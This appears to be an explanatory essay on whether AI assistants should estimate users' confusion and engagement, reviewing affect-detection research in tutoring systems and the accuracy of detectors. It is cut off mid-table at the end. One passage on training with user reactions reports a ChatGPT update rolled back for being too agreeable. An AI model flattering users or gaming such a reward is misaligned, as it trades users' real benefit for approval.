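# Should AI assistants model user confusion and engagement, and at what cost?

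## What does it mean to model a user's confusion or engagement?

User modelling means building software that represents what its users know, what they want, or what state of mind they are in. Work on modelling states of mind has the longest history in intelligent tutoring systems, which teach a subject such as algebra or physics to one learner at a time and adapt to that learner's answers. For about two decades, researchers have been adding affect detection to these systems, which automatically estimates states such as confusion, frustration and boredom. Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now explain the same subjects to the general public, and their developers also have to decide whether the assistant should estimate its user's state of mind and what it should do with the estimate.

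Suppose someone asks an assistant for the chance of drawing two aces in a row from a pack of cards. The assistant explains that the first draw succeeds 4 times in 52, that the second draw depends on the first, and that the two chances combine. The user replies, "ok, so I just multiply them?" Multiplying is right, but the reply doesn't show which numbers the user has in mind. The user may be planning to multiply 4/52 by 4/52, as though the first ace had gone back into the pack, which gives 1 in 169 instead of 1 in 221. A bare "yes" would leave that mistake uncorrected, so the assistant should point out that 3 aces remain among 51 cards. Or the user may be confused about how a simple rule can work when the second draw depends on the first. Then it would help more to ask which step went wrong, or to try the same problem with a pack of five cards. Or the user may be impatient and want only the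 formula, in which case one line, or even "yes", is enough.

We can tell very little of this from the words themselves. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a paper on language models that play users, sorts messages by whether they state doubt, a failure to understand, a mistake or a question, counting only what is explicit. By that rule, the reply about multiplying is a question and probably nothing else, and anything more we conclude about the user is inference.

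### States of feeling and states of knowledge

Tutoring research concentrates on a few states that occur often during learning and are correlated with how much people learn. The *Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol (BROMP) 2.0 Technical and Training Manual* describes them for observers who watch students in classrooms and record how each one appears to feel. Confusion is noticing that something does not fit or make sense and not knowing how to resolve it. Frustration is distress or annoyance, often at being stuck. Boredom is finding the activity dull or tedious. Engaged concentration is focused attention on the task. Earlier work called it flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption, but researchers later renamed it to avoid adopting the rest of his theory. Appearances mislead even trained observers, because students deep in concentration often scowl,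 frustrated students often smile, and a student who has wandered off task may not be bored.

The states also tend to follow one another. In *Dynamics of affective states during complex learning*, D'Mello and Graesser propose that an absorbed learner who meets an impasse becomes confused. Learners who resolve the impasse become absorbed again, while those who don't become frustrated and, if the frustration persists, bored.

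Confusion is a feeling about one's own knowledge, and it doesn't always match what the person knows. D'Mello and Graesser (2014), in *Confusion*, say that a clash between new information and existing beliefs produces confusion only if the person detects the clash. Someone who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones can hold that belief without feeling confused until a simulation shows an elephant and a pebble landing together. People can also feel confused when they are right. In one experiment, learners reported more confusion when a computer tutor told them their correct answers were wrong than when it gave accurate feedback. In the card example, the user who squares 4/52 is wrong but not confused, so even a perfect confusion detector would miss the error. Only checking the content of the reply would catch it.

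Wrong beliefs also have to be inferred. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a search of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, for mistaken ideas about what a programming assistant can do. Human annotators found at least one potential misconception in 450 of 754 conversations, but they could judge only from the wording of the prompts.

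In chat, the assistant's own reply may also confuse the user. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) therefore labels trouble with the task separately from trouble with the AI's answer. In *DIAL* (2025), a paper on simulating long conversations, every example of user confusion starts with the chatbot misremembering the user's history, contradicting itself or writing convoluted sentences. The paper's examples of frustration include a conversation that goes round in circles and a chatbot that keeps talking after the user has asked to stop.

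### Two meanings of engagement

D'Mello (2021), in *Improving student engagement in and with digital learning technologies*, defines engagement with learning software as "a goal-directed state of active and focused involvement", and observes that the technology world often equates the word with usage, counted in logins and clicks. Engaged concentration is a mental state, whereas usage engagement is a business measure of how much people use a product, such as time spent, messages sent or return visits.

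Heavy use and benefit can occur without each other. Ocumpaugh and Baker's field uses the term "gaming the system" for students who exploit a program's hints and shortcuts to advance without learning, which produces many clicks. A person who gets a good answer in one message and leaves produces almost none. OpenAI accepts this point in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), writing that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly and treats this as evidence of usefulness, though habit would produce the same figures.

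"Engagement" can mean absorption in a task or the number of sessions a user has, so evidence that absorbed students learn more does not show that an assistant is good for people because it increases use. A company would also have to show that the extra use consists of absorbed work on something the user wants to get done, which a usage log does not record. Even absorption does not guarantee benefit. Observers record a student as showing engaged concentration even when the student is engrossed in something off task, and *Learning Engagement Coding* (2013), a scheme for rating first-graders, warns that children can be highly engaged while failing a task and can succeed at it while bored.

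### Four degrees of modelling

People who argue about whether an assistant should model its users often mean different things by "model". The mildest practice is responding to what the user just wrote. The reply about multiplying contains a question, so the assistant answers it and gives the right numbers. The designers have built no variable for "confused", although a language model may already form some internal representation of its user without anyone planning it.

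A system can also keep an explicit estimate during a conversation, say a 60% chance that the user is confused, and revise it as new messages arrive. Such an estimate quickly becomes outdated. In *The Half-Life of Epistemic Emotions*, Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues ran detectors over the logs of 122 middle-school students playing a science game, labeling every 20 seconds of play with a state such as confusion or boredom. Confusion had a half-life of 40 to 51 seconds, depending on the detector, meaning that a confused student had a 50% chance of having left that state by then. Boredom had a longer half-life, about a minute and a half on one detector and over five minutes on the other.

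Storing a profile across conversations is a larger step. A moment of confusion that fades within a minute is of little use next week, so a useful profile would record tendencies, such as getting lost when fractions appear or giving up early. Such tendencies can reveal a lot about a person. In *Emotional Learning Analytics*, D'Mello and Jensen describe a study that applied detectors to the logs of 3,707 students who had used a mathematics tutor between 2004 and 2009. The inferred states predicted which students enrolled in college years later. The researchers used existing logs, so a company that only keeps transcripts can still build such a profile long afterwards.

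Finally, a developer can use the estimate as a training target, rewarding the model when users seem less confused or more satisfied after a reply. The estimate then affects how the model responds to every user, and training rewards any reply that improves the estimate, whether or not it helps the user. A user who stops asking questions because the point is clear looks much like one who has given up. User ratings are a similar target, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had rolled back an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable and had changed how it uses feedback.

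The strength of each objection depends on the practice. Errors matter as soon as a system acts on an estimate. Privacy concerns are strongest for stored profiles, and concerns about flattery are strongest when user reactions are used in training.

### Detecting, responding, observing

A system that acts on its estimates of a user's state detects that state, chooses a response and observes the result, which informs its next estimate. D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues review several such tutors in *I Feel Your Pain*. Affective AutoTutor, which taught physics and computer literacy through typed dialogue, monitored conversational cues, body movement and facial features. When it detected confusion, it attributed the confusion to the material ("Some of this material can be confusing") and encouraged the learner to continue. UNC-ITSPOKE, a spoken physics tutor, added an explanation when a learner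 answered correctly but sounded unsure, combining an estimate of the learner's feelings with a check of their knowledge.

Choosing a response is hard because the same state can have different causes. A learner may be bored because the work is too easy or because it is far too hard. Telling bored students how valuable mathematics is may suit some of them, but D'Mello and colleagues cite a finding that less competent students valued the subject less after hearing this, because they took the message as a threat.

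Checking whether a response worked can also mislead. A tutor called GazeTutor used an eye tracker to notice when learners looked away, then told them to pay attention and repeated what they had missed. Their gaze, which the tutor measured, returned to the right parts of the screen, though less reliably over time. They did not report feeling more engaged. A chat assistant normally has only text to observe. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* treats a repeated or reworded prompt as a possible sign that the previous answer failed. That is reasonable, but the absence of complaint is weaker evidence that an answer succeeded. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of assistants that ask clarifying questions, users can feel better understood and be more willing to accept an answer that still contains unresolved problems.

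### Reading the numbers

Researchers train and score detectors against labels, human judgements of the state made by the learner, a peer or a trained observer. The choice of judge matters a great deal. Zambrano and colleagues collected two sets of labels from the same students in the same game:

| State | Share of students' own reports | Share of observers' records |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 31.7% | 4.7% |
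| Confusion | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Frustration | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| Engaged concentration | 28.9% | 82.2% |

Part of the gap may come from timing, because players gave reports only at chosen moments in the game, such as after the tutorial. But part of it is probably real. *Says Who?* points out that a student who works willingly through dull material can look absorbed to an observer while feeling bored.

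These percentages are base rates, or how often a state occurs. The lower the base rate, the larger the share of a detector's alarms that are false. For example, a hypothetical detector catches 70% of confused moments and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If 6.6% of moments are confused, then out of 1,000 moments it raises about 46 correct alarms and 187 false ones, so four in five alarms are false. At a base rate of 13.4%, about two in three are false. The 450 conversations with misconceptions out of 754 do not give a base rate, because a language-model filter had already selected the candidates.

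AUC is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random moment of confusion than to a random moment without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.0. The detectors that Zambrano and colleagues used all scored above 0.65. A detector at 0.65 ranks 65 of every 100 such pairs correctly, so it makes frequent mistakes. AUC also does not depend on the base rate, so a detector with a respectable AUC can still raise many false alarms when confusion is rare.

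Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two observers each record engaged concentration 82% of the time. They would agree by chance about 70% of the time on whether a student is concentrating, so if they actually agree 88% of the time, kappa is only about 0.59. That is just below the 0.6 that Ocumpaugh and colleagues require of new observers, though they concede that every such cut-off is arbitrary.

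The effect size d compares two groups, such as learners with and without an affect-aware tutor. It is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread. If the standard deviation is 10 points and one group averages 2 points more, d is 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the higher-scoring group would beat the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

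### The case for and the case against

Supporters of modelling argue that people often don't say when they are confused. In 1,167 learner responses to AutoTutor, D'Mello and Graesser found only one explicit statement of confusion, although video of the sessions showed numerous emotional episodes. A human tutor can notice silence or a hesitant answer, but software that responds only to literal requests fails learners who don't know what to ask. Feelings also affect thinking, since anxious thoughts, for example, take up working memory. D'Mello and colleagues therefore argue that tutoring systems should address affect despite the difficulty. In *Better to be frustrated than bored*, Baker, D'Mello and colleagues (2010) found that boredom was persistent across three learning environments and associated with poorer learning, and they called for significant effort to detect and respond to both boredom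 and confusion. On this view, an assistant that can tell a confused user from one in a hurry will give both better answers.

Opponents can cite D'Mello and Blanchard's review, which supports affect detection but calls it inherently imperfect. An assistant that mistakes a competent person for a struggling one is slow and condescending. The user also may not have chosen to disclose their state of mind. D'Mello recommends opt-in consent and advises against continual use, because students would rightly feel monitored. Knowing when someone is bored or about to leave is as useful to a company that wants longer sessions as it is to a tutor. An assistant that is unsure what "ok, so I just multiply them?" means can ask in one sentence and let the user decide how much to tell it.

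## How do tutoring systems detect these states, and how accurately?

Most affect detectors learn to predict human labels of students' states from data such as answers, clicks, posture or facial movements. Researchers then test the detector on other students by counting how often its output matches the labels. If the labels are unreliable, a detector can match them and still be wrong about what students felt.

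### Who decides that a student is confused?

Students can report their own state when the software interrupts them, or afterwards while watching a recording of themselves. Other students or trained judges can label the same recording, and trained observers can watch a class live. Zambrano, Baker and colleagues, in *From Reaction to Anticipation*, list the weaknesses of these methods. Observers make systematic errors and have biases. Students may give the answer they think the researcher wants, try to look good, or fail to notice what they feel. It is unclear which method is more accurate.

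Graesser, McDaniel and colleagues (2006), in *Detection of Emotions during Learning with AutoTutor*, measured how far such judges agree. They had 28 undergraduates spend 32 minutes answering questions about computer literacy from AutoTutor, the typed-dialogue tutor. Each student then watched a video of their own face and screen, which stopped every 20 seconds, and chose from seven options: boredom, confusion, flow, frustration, delight, surprise or neutral. A week later, each student judged another student's video in the same way. Two research assistants with training in reading facial movements judged all the videos. The judges could also pause a video themselves whenever they noticed an emotion between stops. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was low:

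| Pair of judges | All moments | Moments the judges picked themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Learner and fellow student | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Learner and each trained judge | 0.14 and 0.16 | 0.31 and 0.24 |
| Fellow student and each trained judge | 0.14 and 0.18 | 0.36 and 0.37 |
| The two trained judges | 0.36 | 0.71 |

A program that copied one of the trained judges perfectly would still agree with the learners at a kappa of only about 0.15. The figure of 0.71 shows that people can agree when an emotion is obvious, but it comes from at most 180 moments for any pair of judges, compared with about 2,500 regular stops. At the regular stops, the most common label was neutral, and there was often little to see. Graesser and colleagues concluded that it is unclear whether the learner or the expert should be the standard, and suggested that a combined score might be the most defensible.

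BROMP requires new classroom observers to reach a kappa of 0.6, which is higher than the agreement between judges of the AutoTutor videos, probably in part because the observers' cases are easier. A BROMP observer watches one student until a state becomes visible or 20 seconds pass, and records nothing if unsure. Observers can also see the whole student and how the work is going, and hear what the student says to classmates, whereas the AutoTutor judges saw only the student's face and screen.

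### How often the states occur

D'Mello (2013), in *A Selective Meta-Analysis on the Relative Incidence of Discrete Affective States*, combined 24 studies of 1,740 learners in five countries, from middle-school pupils to adults. The learners used tutoring systems, educational games, simulations and simpler programs. Of the 14 states analysed, engaged concentration was consistently frequent, while anger, disgust, sadness, fear, anxiety and surprise were consistently rare. The rates of boredom, confusion, curiosity, happiness and frustration varied substantially between studies. The source of the judgements (learners or observers) and the setting (classroom or laboratory) accounted for more of the variation than the sophistication of the technology or the length of the session.

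Three sets of figures show how large these differences can be. *A Motivationally Supportive Affect-Sensitive AutoTutor* (D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser, 2011) reports the first, an average over five AutoTutor studies. The second comes from middle-school students who reported their own states to Zambrano and Baker's team while using ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor. The third comes from BROMP observers who watched eighth- and ninth-graders play Physics Playground, a game in which players draw ramps and levers to move a ball.

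| State | AutoTutor, five studies | ASSISTments, students' own reports | Physics Playground, observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged concentration | 24% | 27.8% | 77.6% |
| Boredom | 18% | 18.2% | 4.3% |
| Confusion | 17% | 16.5% | 2.3% |
| Frustration | 13% | 8.3% | 13.5% |
| Neutral or none | 19% | 29.0% | not a category |

Confusion is about seven times as common in the AutoTutor figures as in the Physics Playground figures. The game may have confused fewer people, but the observers also had no neutral category, so a student working calmly would probably have counted as concentrating. Zambrano and colleagues similarly suspect that some students who chose "none" in their data might have looked absorbed to an expert.

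### The AutoTutor detector

Affective AutoTutor chooses among four labels: boredom, confusion, frustration and neutral. Its three sources of evidence, or channels, are dialogue, posture and the face. Earlier work with the tutor had linked learners' emotions to the quality of their answers, the feedback they had just received and the directness of the tutor's hints, so the dialogue is informative even without a camera. D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser describe how the system combines the channels:

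1. Each channel separately estimates how likely each state is.
2. Each channel passes "activation" to the states, weighted by how accurately that channel has detected each state in past tests.
3. The states pass activation to one another. Related states, such as confusion and frustration, strengthen each other, and unrelated states weaken each other.
4. The system selects the state with the most activation and attaches a confidence value.

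This method, a spreading-activation network, works like a weighted vote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the posture channel scores boredom at 0.60 and confusion at 0.40, while the face channel scores boredom at 0.45 and confusion at 0.55. Simple addition favours boredom, by 1.05 to 0.95. But suppose the face channel has been accurate on confusion but not on boredom, so its weights are 0.7 and 0.4, while posture has a weight of 0.5 for both. Boredom then gets 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.48, confusion gets 0.20 + 0.39 = 0.59, and the system selects confusion. Any evidence of frustration would increase confusion's lead in the third step.

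The detector was right about 50% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. That gives a kappa of (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.33, close to the 0.36 between the two trained judges. The comparison is rough, because the judges chose among seven labels and the detector among four. Still, it suggests that the detector's mistakes come as much from the difficulty of the task as from poor engineering.

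The tutor's rules used the detector's label along with the detector's confidence, the previous state, the learner's overall ability and the quality of the latest answer. The label was wrong half the time, but the tutor still improved learning for students who began with little knowledge of the subject.

### Detection from activity logs

Posture sensors and cameras are awkward to install in every school, so many researchers use only the software's log of what students do. A bored student may act rarely or repeat an action aimlessly, and a confused one may ask for hints or take a long time over a step. Detectors built on these logs can run on data that a school already has.

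The ASSISTments detectors are the standard example. In *Affective States and State Tests*, Pardos, Baker and colleagues (2014) used them to study how students' states during the school year relate to their end-of-year results. As D'Mello and Jensen describe the method, BROMP observers first labelled 229 students working in school computer labs. The researchers then matched each observation with the student's log at that time, including right and wrong answers, hint requests and response times. They trained a separate program to distinguish each state from all the others, such as bored from not bored, and tested it on students left out of the training.

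Accuracy for the four states ranged from 0.632 to 0.678 on a measure similar to AUC. For two behaviours, being off task and gaming the system, it was 0.802 to 0.819. The gap makes sense because the log records the actions that make up gaming the system but gives only indirect evidence of boredom. A two-minute pause may mean the student is thinking hard, has given up or has left the room.

More data doesn't remove this difficulty. D'Mello and Jensen also describe a study by Hutt, Grafsgaard and D'Mello of Algebra Nation, an online mathematics platform, in which 69,174 students gave 133,966 self-reports rating 18 states such as boredom, curiosity and mind wandering. The detectors predicted these ratings from 22 general features, such as playing or pausing a video, from the five minutes before each report. The correlation between predicted and reported states averaged 0.25, ranging from 0.08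 for surprise to 0.34 for happiness. Squaring 0.25 gives about 0.06, so the typical detector accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in reports. That may be enough to compare the average boredom of two lessons taken by thousands of students, but it is little help in judging whether one student is bored at a given moment.

### Cameras in a classroom

A camera records signs of feeling that logs don't capture. Most early work on faces took place in laboratories, where the lighting is steady and students aren't talking to each other. Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues (2016), in *Using Video to Automatically Detect Learner Affect in Computer-Enabled Classrooms*, tried face detection in a school. They put $30 webcams on the computers of 137 students playing Physics Playground while BROMP observers labelled the students' states. Commercial software estimated head position and the activity of 19 facial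 muscle groups in the seconds before each label, and a separate program measured body movement. The team trained detectors on data from two-thirds of the students and tested them on the rest, repeating this 150 times with different random splits.

The detectors reached an AUC of 0.649 for confusion, 0.679 for engaged concentration, 0.631 for frustration and 0.610 for boredom. Delight was much easier to detect, at 0.867, because students smile and move about when they are pleased. Confusion showed mainly in head turns and eyebrow movements, while engaged concentration hardly showed on the face. These figures probably overstate accuracy a little, because the team tried 14 learning methods and several time windows and reported the best result for each state.

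The software also failed to find a face in about a third of cases, because students turned away, covered their faces or moved too fast. In *Accuracy vs. Availability Heuristic in Multimodal Affect Detection in the Wild*, Bosch, Chen and colleagues addressed this by adding the game's activity logs. Video alone worked in 65% of cases, and video with logs worked in 98%. The average AUC was 0.668 for video, 0.569 for logs and 0.637 for the combination, so adding logs let the detector work in far more cases but did not make it more accurate.

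### New days and different students

A detector may rely on incidental features of its training data, such as the lighting in a room on a particular morning. Bosch and colleagues therefore trained their video detectors on one day and tested them on different students on another. The average AUC was 0.627, compared with 0.640 for training and testing on the same day. For confusion, it fell from 0.665 to 0.639. AUC fell about as little when the detectors were tested on different class periods. These results are encouraging, although the data from both days came from the same school, game and overall group of students.

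The researchers also trained detectors on boys and tested them on girls, and vice versa, then did the same with students they perceived as white and non-white. On average, accuracy did not fall. Detectors had an average AUC of 0.730 when tested on the other gender and 0.724 when tested on the same gender. In one case, a confusion detector trained on white students had a higher AUC when tested on non-white students (0.766) than on white students (0.673). The researchers attributed this to differences in how often observers had recorded confusion in each group.

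The small number of examples is another reason for caution. Only about 35 of the confusion detector's 1,305 usable observations (2.7%) were labelled confused, and splitting these by ethnicity leaves very few in each group. The researchers also judged ethnicity from the videos and had to put everyone who did not look white into one group. The results show no large failure across groups, but a moderate one could easily have gone undetected.

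Studies disagree on whether log-based detectors work on groups of students they weren't trained on. In a 2014 study that Bosch and colleagues cite, Ocumpaugh and colleagues built detectors for urban, suburban and rural students. Detectors trained on all three groups had an average AUC of 0.65, but those trained on one group and tested on another fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. D'Mello and Jensen, by contrast, report that models trained on one cluster of Algebra Nation students worked about as well on the other clusters. Algebra Nation's much larger sample and more general features may explain the difference. Good results in one kind of school don't guarantee good results in another, so a developer would have to test each group.

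A detector can have the same AUC for two groups and still treat them differently. Observers in the Physics Playground study recorded confusion in 3.0% of observations of girls and 1.1% of observations of boys. At those rates, if a detector caught the same share of confused moments in both groups and had the same false-alarm rate, a larger share of its alarms about boys would be false. We can't tell from the labels whether the girls were confused more often, showed it more openly or looked more confused to the observers.

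### Does adding more channels help?

Any one signal is ambiguous. A furrowed brow may mean that someone is confused or that they are squinting at something far away. Combining channels should help to separate these cases. *A Review and Meta-Analysis of Multimodal Affect Detection Systems* (D'Mello and Kory, 2015) compared the accuracy of 90 multimodal systems with that of the best single channel in each. The combination was 9.8% more accurate on average, and 85% of the systems improved by more than 1%.

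The gain was 12.7% for systems trained on actors' expressions, 8.2% where experimenters had induced the emotion, for example with films, and only 4.6% for natural expressions. These are relative improvements, so a detector that was right 60% of the time with its best channel would reach about 62.8% with a gain of 4.6%. Actors tend to exaggerate, and their face and voice express the same thing at the same time. People who actually feel the emotion are less consistent. In a study by Hoque and colleagues, 90% of natural expressions of frustration included a smile, compared with 10% of acted ones, so a detector trained on actors might mistake a frustrated student for a happy one.

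Much of the literature in this review has little bearing on tutoring. More than half of the systems used acted data, and more than half dealt mainly with basic emotions such as anger and fear, which are rare during learning. Half of the studies had 12 participants or fewer, and 62% tested their detectors on people who also appeared in the training data. A detector can do well on such a test by learning how particular people look when annoyed, which doesn't help with a new user.

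Another reason extra channels add little is that they often carry the same information. The accuracy of the best single channel accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the accuracy of the combined systems. An additional channel is more valuable as a backup in natural settings, where a face may be out of view or a student may not be typing.

### What has improved?

Detectors now cover far more students than the early laboratory systems did, and many use only logs. Accuracy has also risen in some cases. Since 2017, deep-learning detectors, which analyse whole sequences of actions, have reached or approached an AUC of 0.8 for many states.

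Zambrano and colleagues got more modest results using self-reports collected from 312 ASSISTments students between 2021 and 2023. Their best detectors had an AUC of 0.727 for frustration, 0.671 for confusion, 0.638 for boredom and 0.503 for engaged concentration, the last of which is no better than guessing. The concentration detector flagged 49.5% of the moments when students reported being bored, but only 36.7% of those when they reported concentrating. The sample was small, with only 42 reports of confusion in the data used for training and testing, and a larger dataset might give better results.

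The same researchers also tried to predict a state before the student reported it. They did better than chance up to 120 seconds ahead for confusion, 50 seconds for boredom and 40 seconds for frustration. A tutor could use these forecasts to step in before a student becomes frustrated, though forecasts that are merely better than chance would often lead it to step in unnecessarily.

*DASKT* (2025) presents a method of simulating students' states from ASSISTments data. Its output agreed with that of the older log-based detector on 80.3% of questions for boredom, 74.6% for concentration and 72.7% for confusion. These percentages can't be compared directly with the other results, because they measure agreement between two programs, and the older program often disagrees with human observers. Adding the simulated states to two models that predict a student's next answers raised the models' AUC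 by about 2%, whereas adding the older detector's output raised it by less than 1%. Better prediction of answers is useful to a tutor, but it doesn't show that a student labelled "confused" feels confused.

### How many alarms are correct?

Besides the base rate, the share of alarms that are correct depends on two properties of the detector. Sensitivity is the share of confused moments that it catches, and specificity is the share of other moments that it correctly leaves alone:

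share of alarms that are correct = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

At the AutoTutor base rate of 17%, students are confused in 170 of every 1,000 moments and not confused in 830. A hypothetical detector with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity would catch 119 of the confused moments and wrongly flag 249 of the others, so about 32% of its 368 alarms would be correct. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would catch 153 and wrongly flag 83, so about 65% of its alarms would be correct.

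A system that checks every 20 seconds makes 90 checks in a half-hour session. The weaker detector would raise about 33 alarms, 22 of them false, and the stronger one about 21, with 7 or 8 false. Offering help at every alarm would be tiresome with either detector.

Real detectors can do worse when a state is rare. Bosch and colleagues published the rates for their classroom video detectors, and the last column here follows from them by the same formula:

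| State | Moments caught | Other moments wrongly flagged | Base rate | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 41.5% | 25.1% | 2.7% | about 4% |
| Boredom | 58.1% | 36.1% | 4.1% | about 6% |
| Frustration | 58.8% | 37.4% | 14.3% | about 21% |
| Engaged concentration | 65.5% | 39.1% | 74.7% | about 83% |

The confusion detector missed more than half of the confused moments, and about 22 of every 23 alarms were false. An alarm raised the chance of confusion only from 2.7% to a little over 4%. If students were confused 17% of the time, about a quarter of the same detector's alarms would be right. The 83% for engaged concentration is only 8 points better than the 75% a program would get by labelling every student as concentrating. The confusion detector's overall accuracy of 74% means very little, because a program that never reported confusion would score 97%.

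Some of these false alarms may be real confusion that the observer missed, since students in the science-game study described earlier reported confusion about twice as often as observers recorded it. We can't tell from the labels how often this happens.

A designer can reduce false alarms by setting a higher threshold or waiting for a second alarm. If the 70% detector had to flag two checks in a row, and its errors on the two were independent, about 53% of its alarms would be correct instead of 32%. But it would catch only 49% of confused moments. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because a student who squints at the screen is likely to look confused at both checks, and confusion often passes within a minute.

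## Is confusion bad for learning, and is engagement good for it?

Even a tutor that could detect confusion perfectly would have to decide whether to clear it up right away. It should if confusion gets in the way of learning, but immediate help could do harm if people come to understand difficult material by working through their confusion. Most of the evidence that engaged concentration helps learning is correlational, though few people would argue that it's harmful.

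### How confusion could produce learning

D'Mello and Graesser build on the psychologist Jean Piaget's idea that people learn when new information conflicts with what they already believe. In their account, a person notices a contradiction, feels confused and turns their attention to whatever doesn't fit. To resolve the confusion, the person has to stop, compare explanations and revise a belief, and this effort produces deeper understanding and more durable memories. Because the learning comes from the effort, a learner who feels confused but skips to the next page gains no more than one who never noticed the problem.

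The user who squares 4/52 to find the chance of drawing two aces shows how this could work. An assistant could ask the user to apply the same method to a pack of five cards with only one ace. Squaring 1/5 gives a 1 in 25 chance of drawing two aces, which is impossible with one ace in the pack. A user who sees this has a reason to ask what changed after the first draw. The answer is the rule they were missing, that the chance of drawing a second ace depends on which cards are left.

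D'Mello and Graesser also propose limits on when confusion helps. The discrepancy has to be large enough for people to notice but not so large that it flusters them. They also have to stay with the puzzle long enough to try to resolve it, but not so long that they become frustrated. D'Mello and Graesser suggest a "zone of optimal confusion" between these limits, but they have not measured where it begins or ends, and they expect it to vary with the person and the task. A designer therefore can't use the theory to work out how many seconds to wait before helping.

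Early observations fitted the theory. D'Mello and Graesser describe a study of human physics tutoring by VanLehn and colleagues, which found that students rarely learned a concept without first reaching an impasse, regardless of what the tutor explained. Craig, Graesser and colleagues observed 34 AutoTutor learners every five minutes, and confusion was the only emotion that significantly predicted how much they learned. But students willing to tackle hard questions may have been both more confused and better learners. To test whether confusion itself helped, researchers had to induce it.

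### Experiments with contradictions

D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues (2014), in *Confusion can be beneficial for learning*, did this in two experiments on scientific reasoning. Students discussed descriptions of research studies, many of them flawed, with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. In one example from Lehman (2014), *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning*, the student and the two characters had to decide whether a study of a diet pill had used an appropriate comparison group. That group had taken nothing, when it should have taken a placebo.

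The characters' opinions came in four versions: both were right, only the tutor was right, only the fellow student was right, or both were wrong. The real student then had to choose an answer. The version with both characters right was the control, because it contained no contradiction or false information.

Mempowered's *Desirable difficulty for effective learning*, a blog summary of the paper, describes the experiments. The first had 64 students and four opportunities for contradiction in each discussion. It caused little confusion, so in the second, with 76 students, the characters agreed at first and disagreed later. Some of the second experiment's discussions also included an explanatory text to help students resolve their confusion.

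The researchers measured confusion by asking students about it and by looking at the answers they chose right after a contradiction, since confused students are more likely to guess. The answers were the more sensitive measure because students were reluctant to admit confusion.

Students who were confused by the contradictions learned substantially more from those discussions than from the control discussions, as measured by multiple-choice questions and by how well they found flaws in new studies. The other students learned about as much from both. D'Mello and Graesser report a similar result from the experiment in which a computer tutor marked correct answers as wrong. Students who got this false feedback learned more than those who got accurate feedback, but only if they reported being confused.

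The researchers controlled which discussions contained a contradiction, but not which students it confused. Attentive students are more likely to notice that two characters disagree, and they may also learn more from the disagreement for reasons unrelated to confusion.

A smaller experiment gives a clearer view of the numbers. Lehman and Graesser (2014), in *Impact of Agent Role on Confusion Induction and Learning*, repeated the procedure with 32 undergraduates and two fellow-student characters, one female and one male, in place of a tutor and a student. They then split the cases into those with less and more reported confusion. The table shows how often students found the flaw in a new study that resembled the one they had discussed:

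| What the characters said | Less confused | More confused |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 57% | 27% |
| Only the female character right | 53% | 65% |
| Only the male character right | 47% | 60% |
| Both wrong | 50% | 22% |

Among the more confused cases, the success rate was 27% when both characters were right and 60% or 65% when they disagreed. Much of the apparent benefit of disagreement comes from that very low 27%, which appears to represent 3 successes in 11 cases. Students who heard no disagreement and felt little confusion succeeded 57% of the time, nearly as often as confused students who heard disagreement. Confused students did worst of all when both characters were wrong, although they had read an explanatory text before the test. Confusion seems to have helped only when someone had also given the right answer.

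When learners weren't grouped by confusion, their scores did not differ reliably across the four versions. On a harder test, with new studies that were less like the originals, scores did not differ reliably even when learners were grouped. Teachers who plant contradictions for a whole class therefore can't count on raising its average score, since they can't control who will be confused or who will resolve the confusion.

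### Other ways of causing confusion

*Not all confusion is productive* (Denton, Sullins and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways of confusing students other than contradiction. It used physics videos that paused for about four minutes before giving students the information they needed.

One group had to explain a "breakdown scenario", a description of something that doesn't work as expected. For example, someone shakes a thin string tied to a thick one of the same length. Waves travel more slowly along the thick string, so it should have more crests, but in the scenario it has fewer. A second group answered deep questions, such as how and why water moves when a wave passes through it. A third solved a numerical problem. The control group spent the same time reflecting on what they had heard. The video then continued and gave the answer.

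On a 13-question test, students who worked on breakdown scenarios improved by an average of 2.55 points, compared with 1.32 for deep questions, 0.80 for numerical problems and 0.82 for the control group. The effect size for breakdown scenarios relative to the control was d = 0.63, which is fairly large for about four minutes' work at each pause.

The statistical evidence is weaker than this suggests. Denton and colleagues first tested whether the four groups differed and reported a p-value of 0.07, meaning a 7% chance of differences at least this large if all the methods worked equally well. But they used a one-tailed test, which makes no sense for comparing four groups, and the usual calculation gives about 0.15. They then chose the breakdown group for a separate comparison because its score stood out, which makes a chance finding more likely. They also excluded students whose attention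 wandered for more than 5% of the video, so the main analysis covered only 102 of the 178 participants.

The results also don't include a measure of how confused each student was. The numerical problems may have failed because they confused nobody, or because they confused students without helping them. The experiment gives some reason to try breakdown scenarios, but it doesn't show that the other two methods are useless.

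### Thirty-nine papers on feelings and results

Karumbaiah, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *How does Students’ Affect in Virtual Learning Relate to Their Outcomes?*, searched 1,861 papers and found 39 that related specific states to an outcome measured outside the software, such as a knowledge test, a course grade or college enrolment. They counted how many studies found each kind of relationship:

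| State | Studies | Positive only | No relationship | Negative only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
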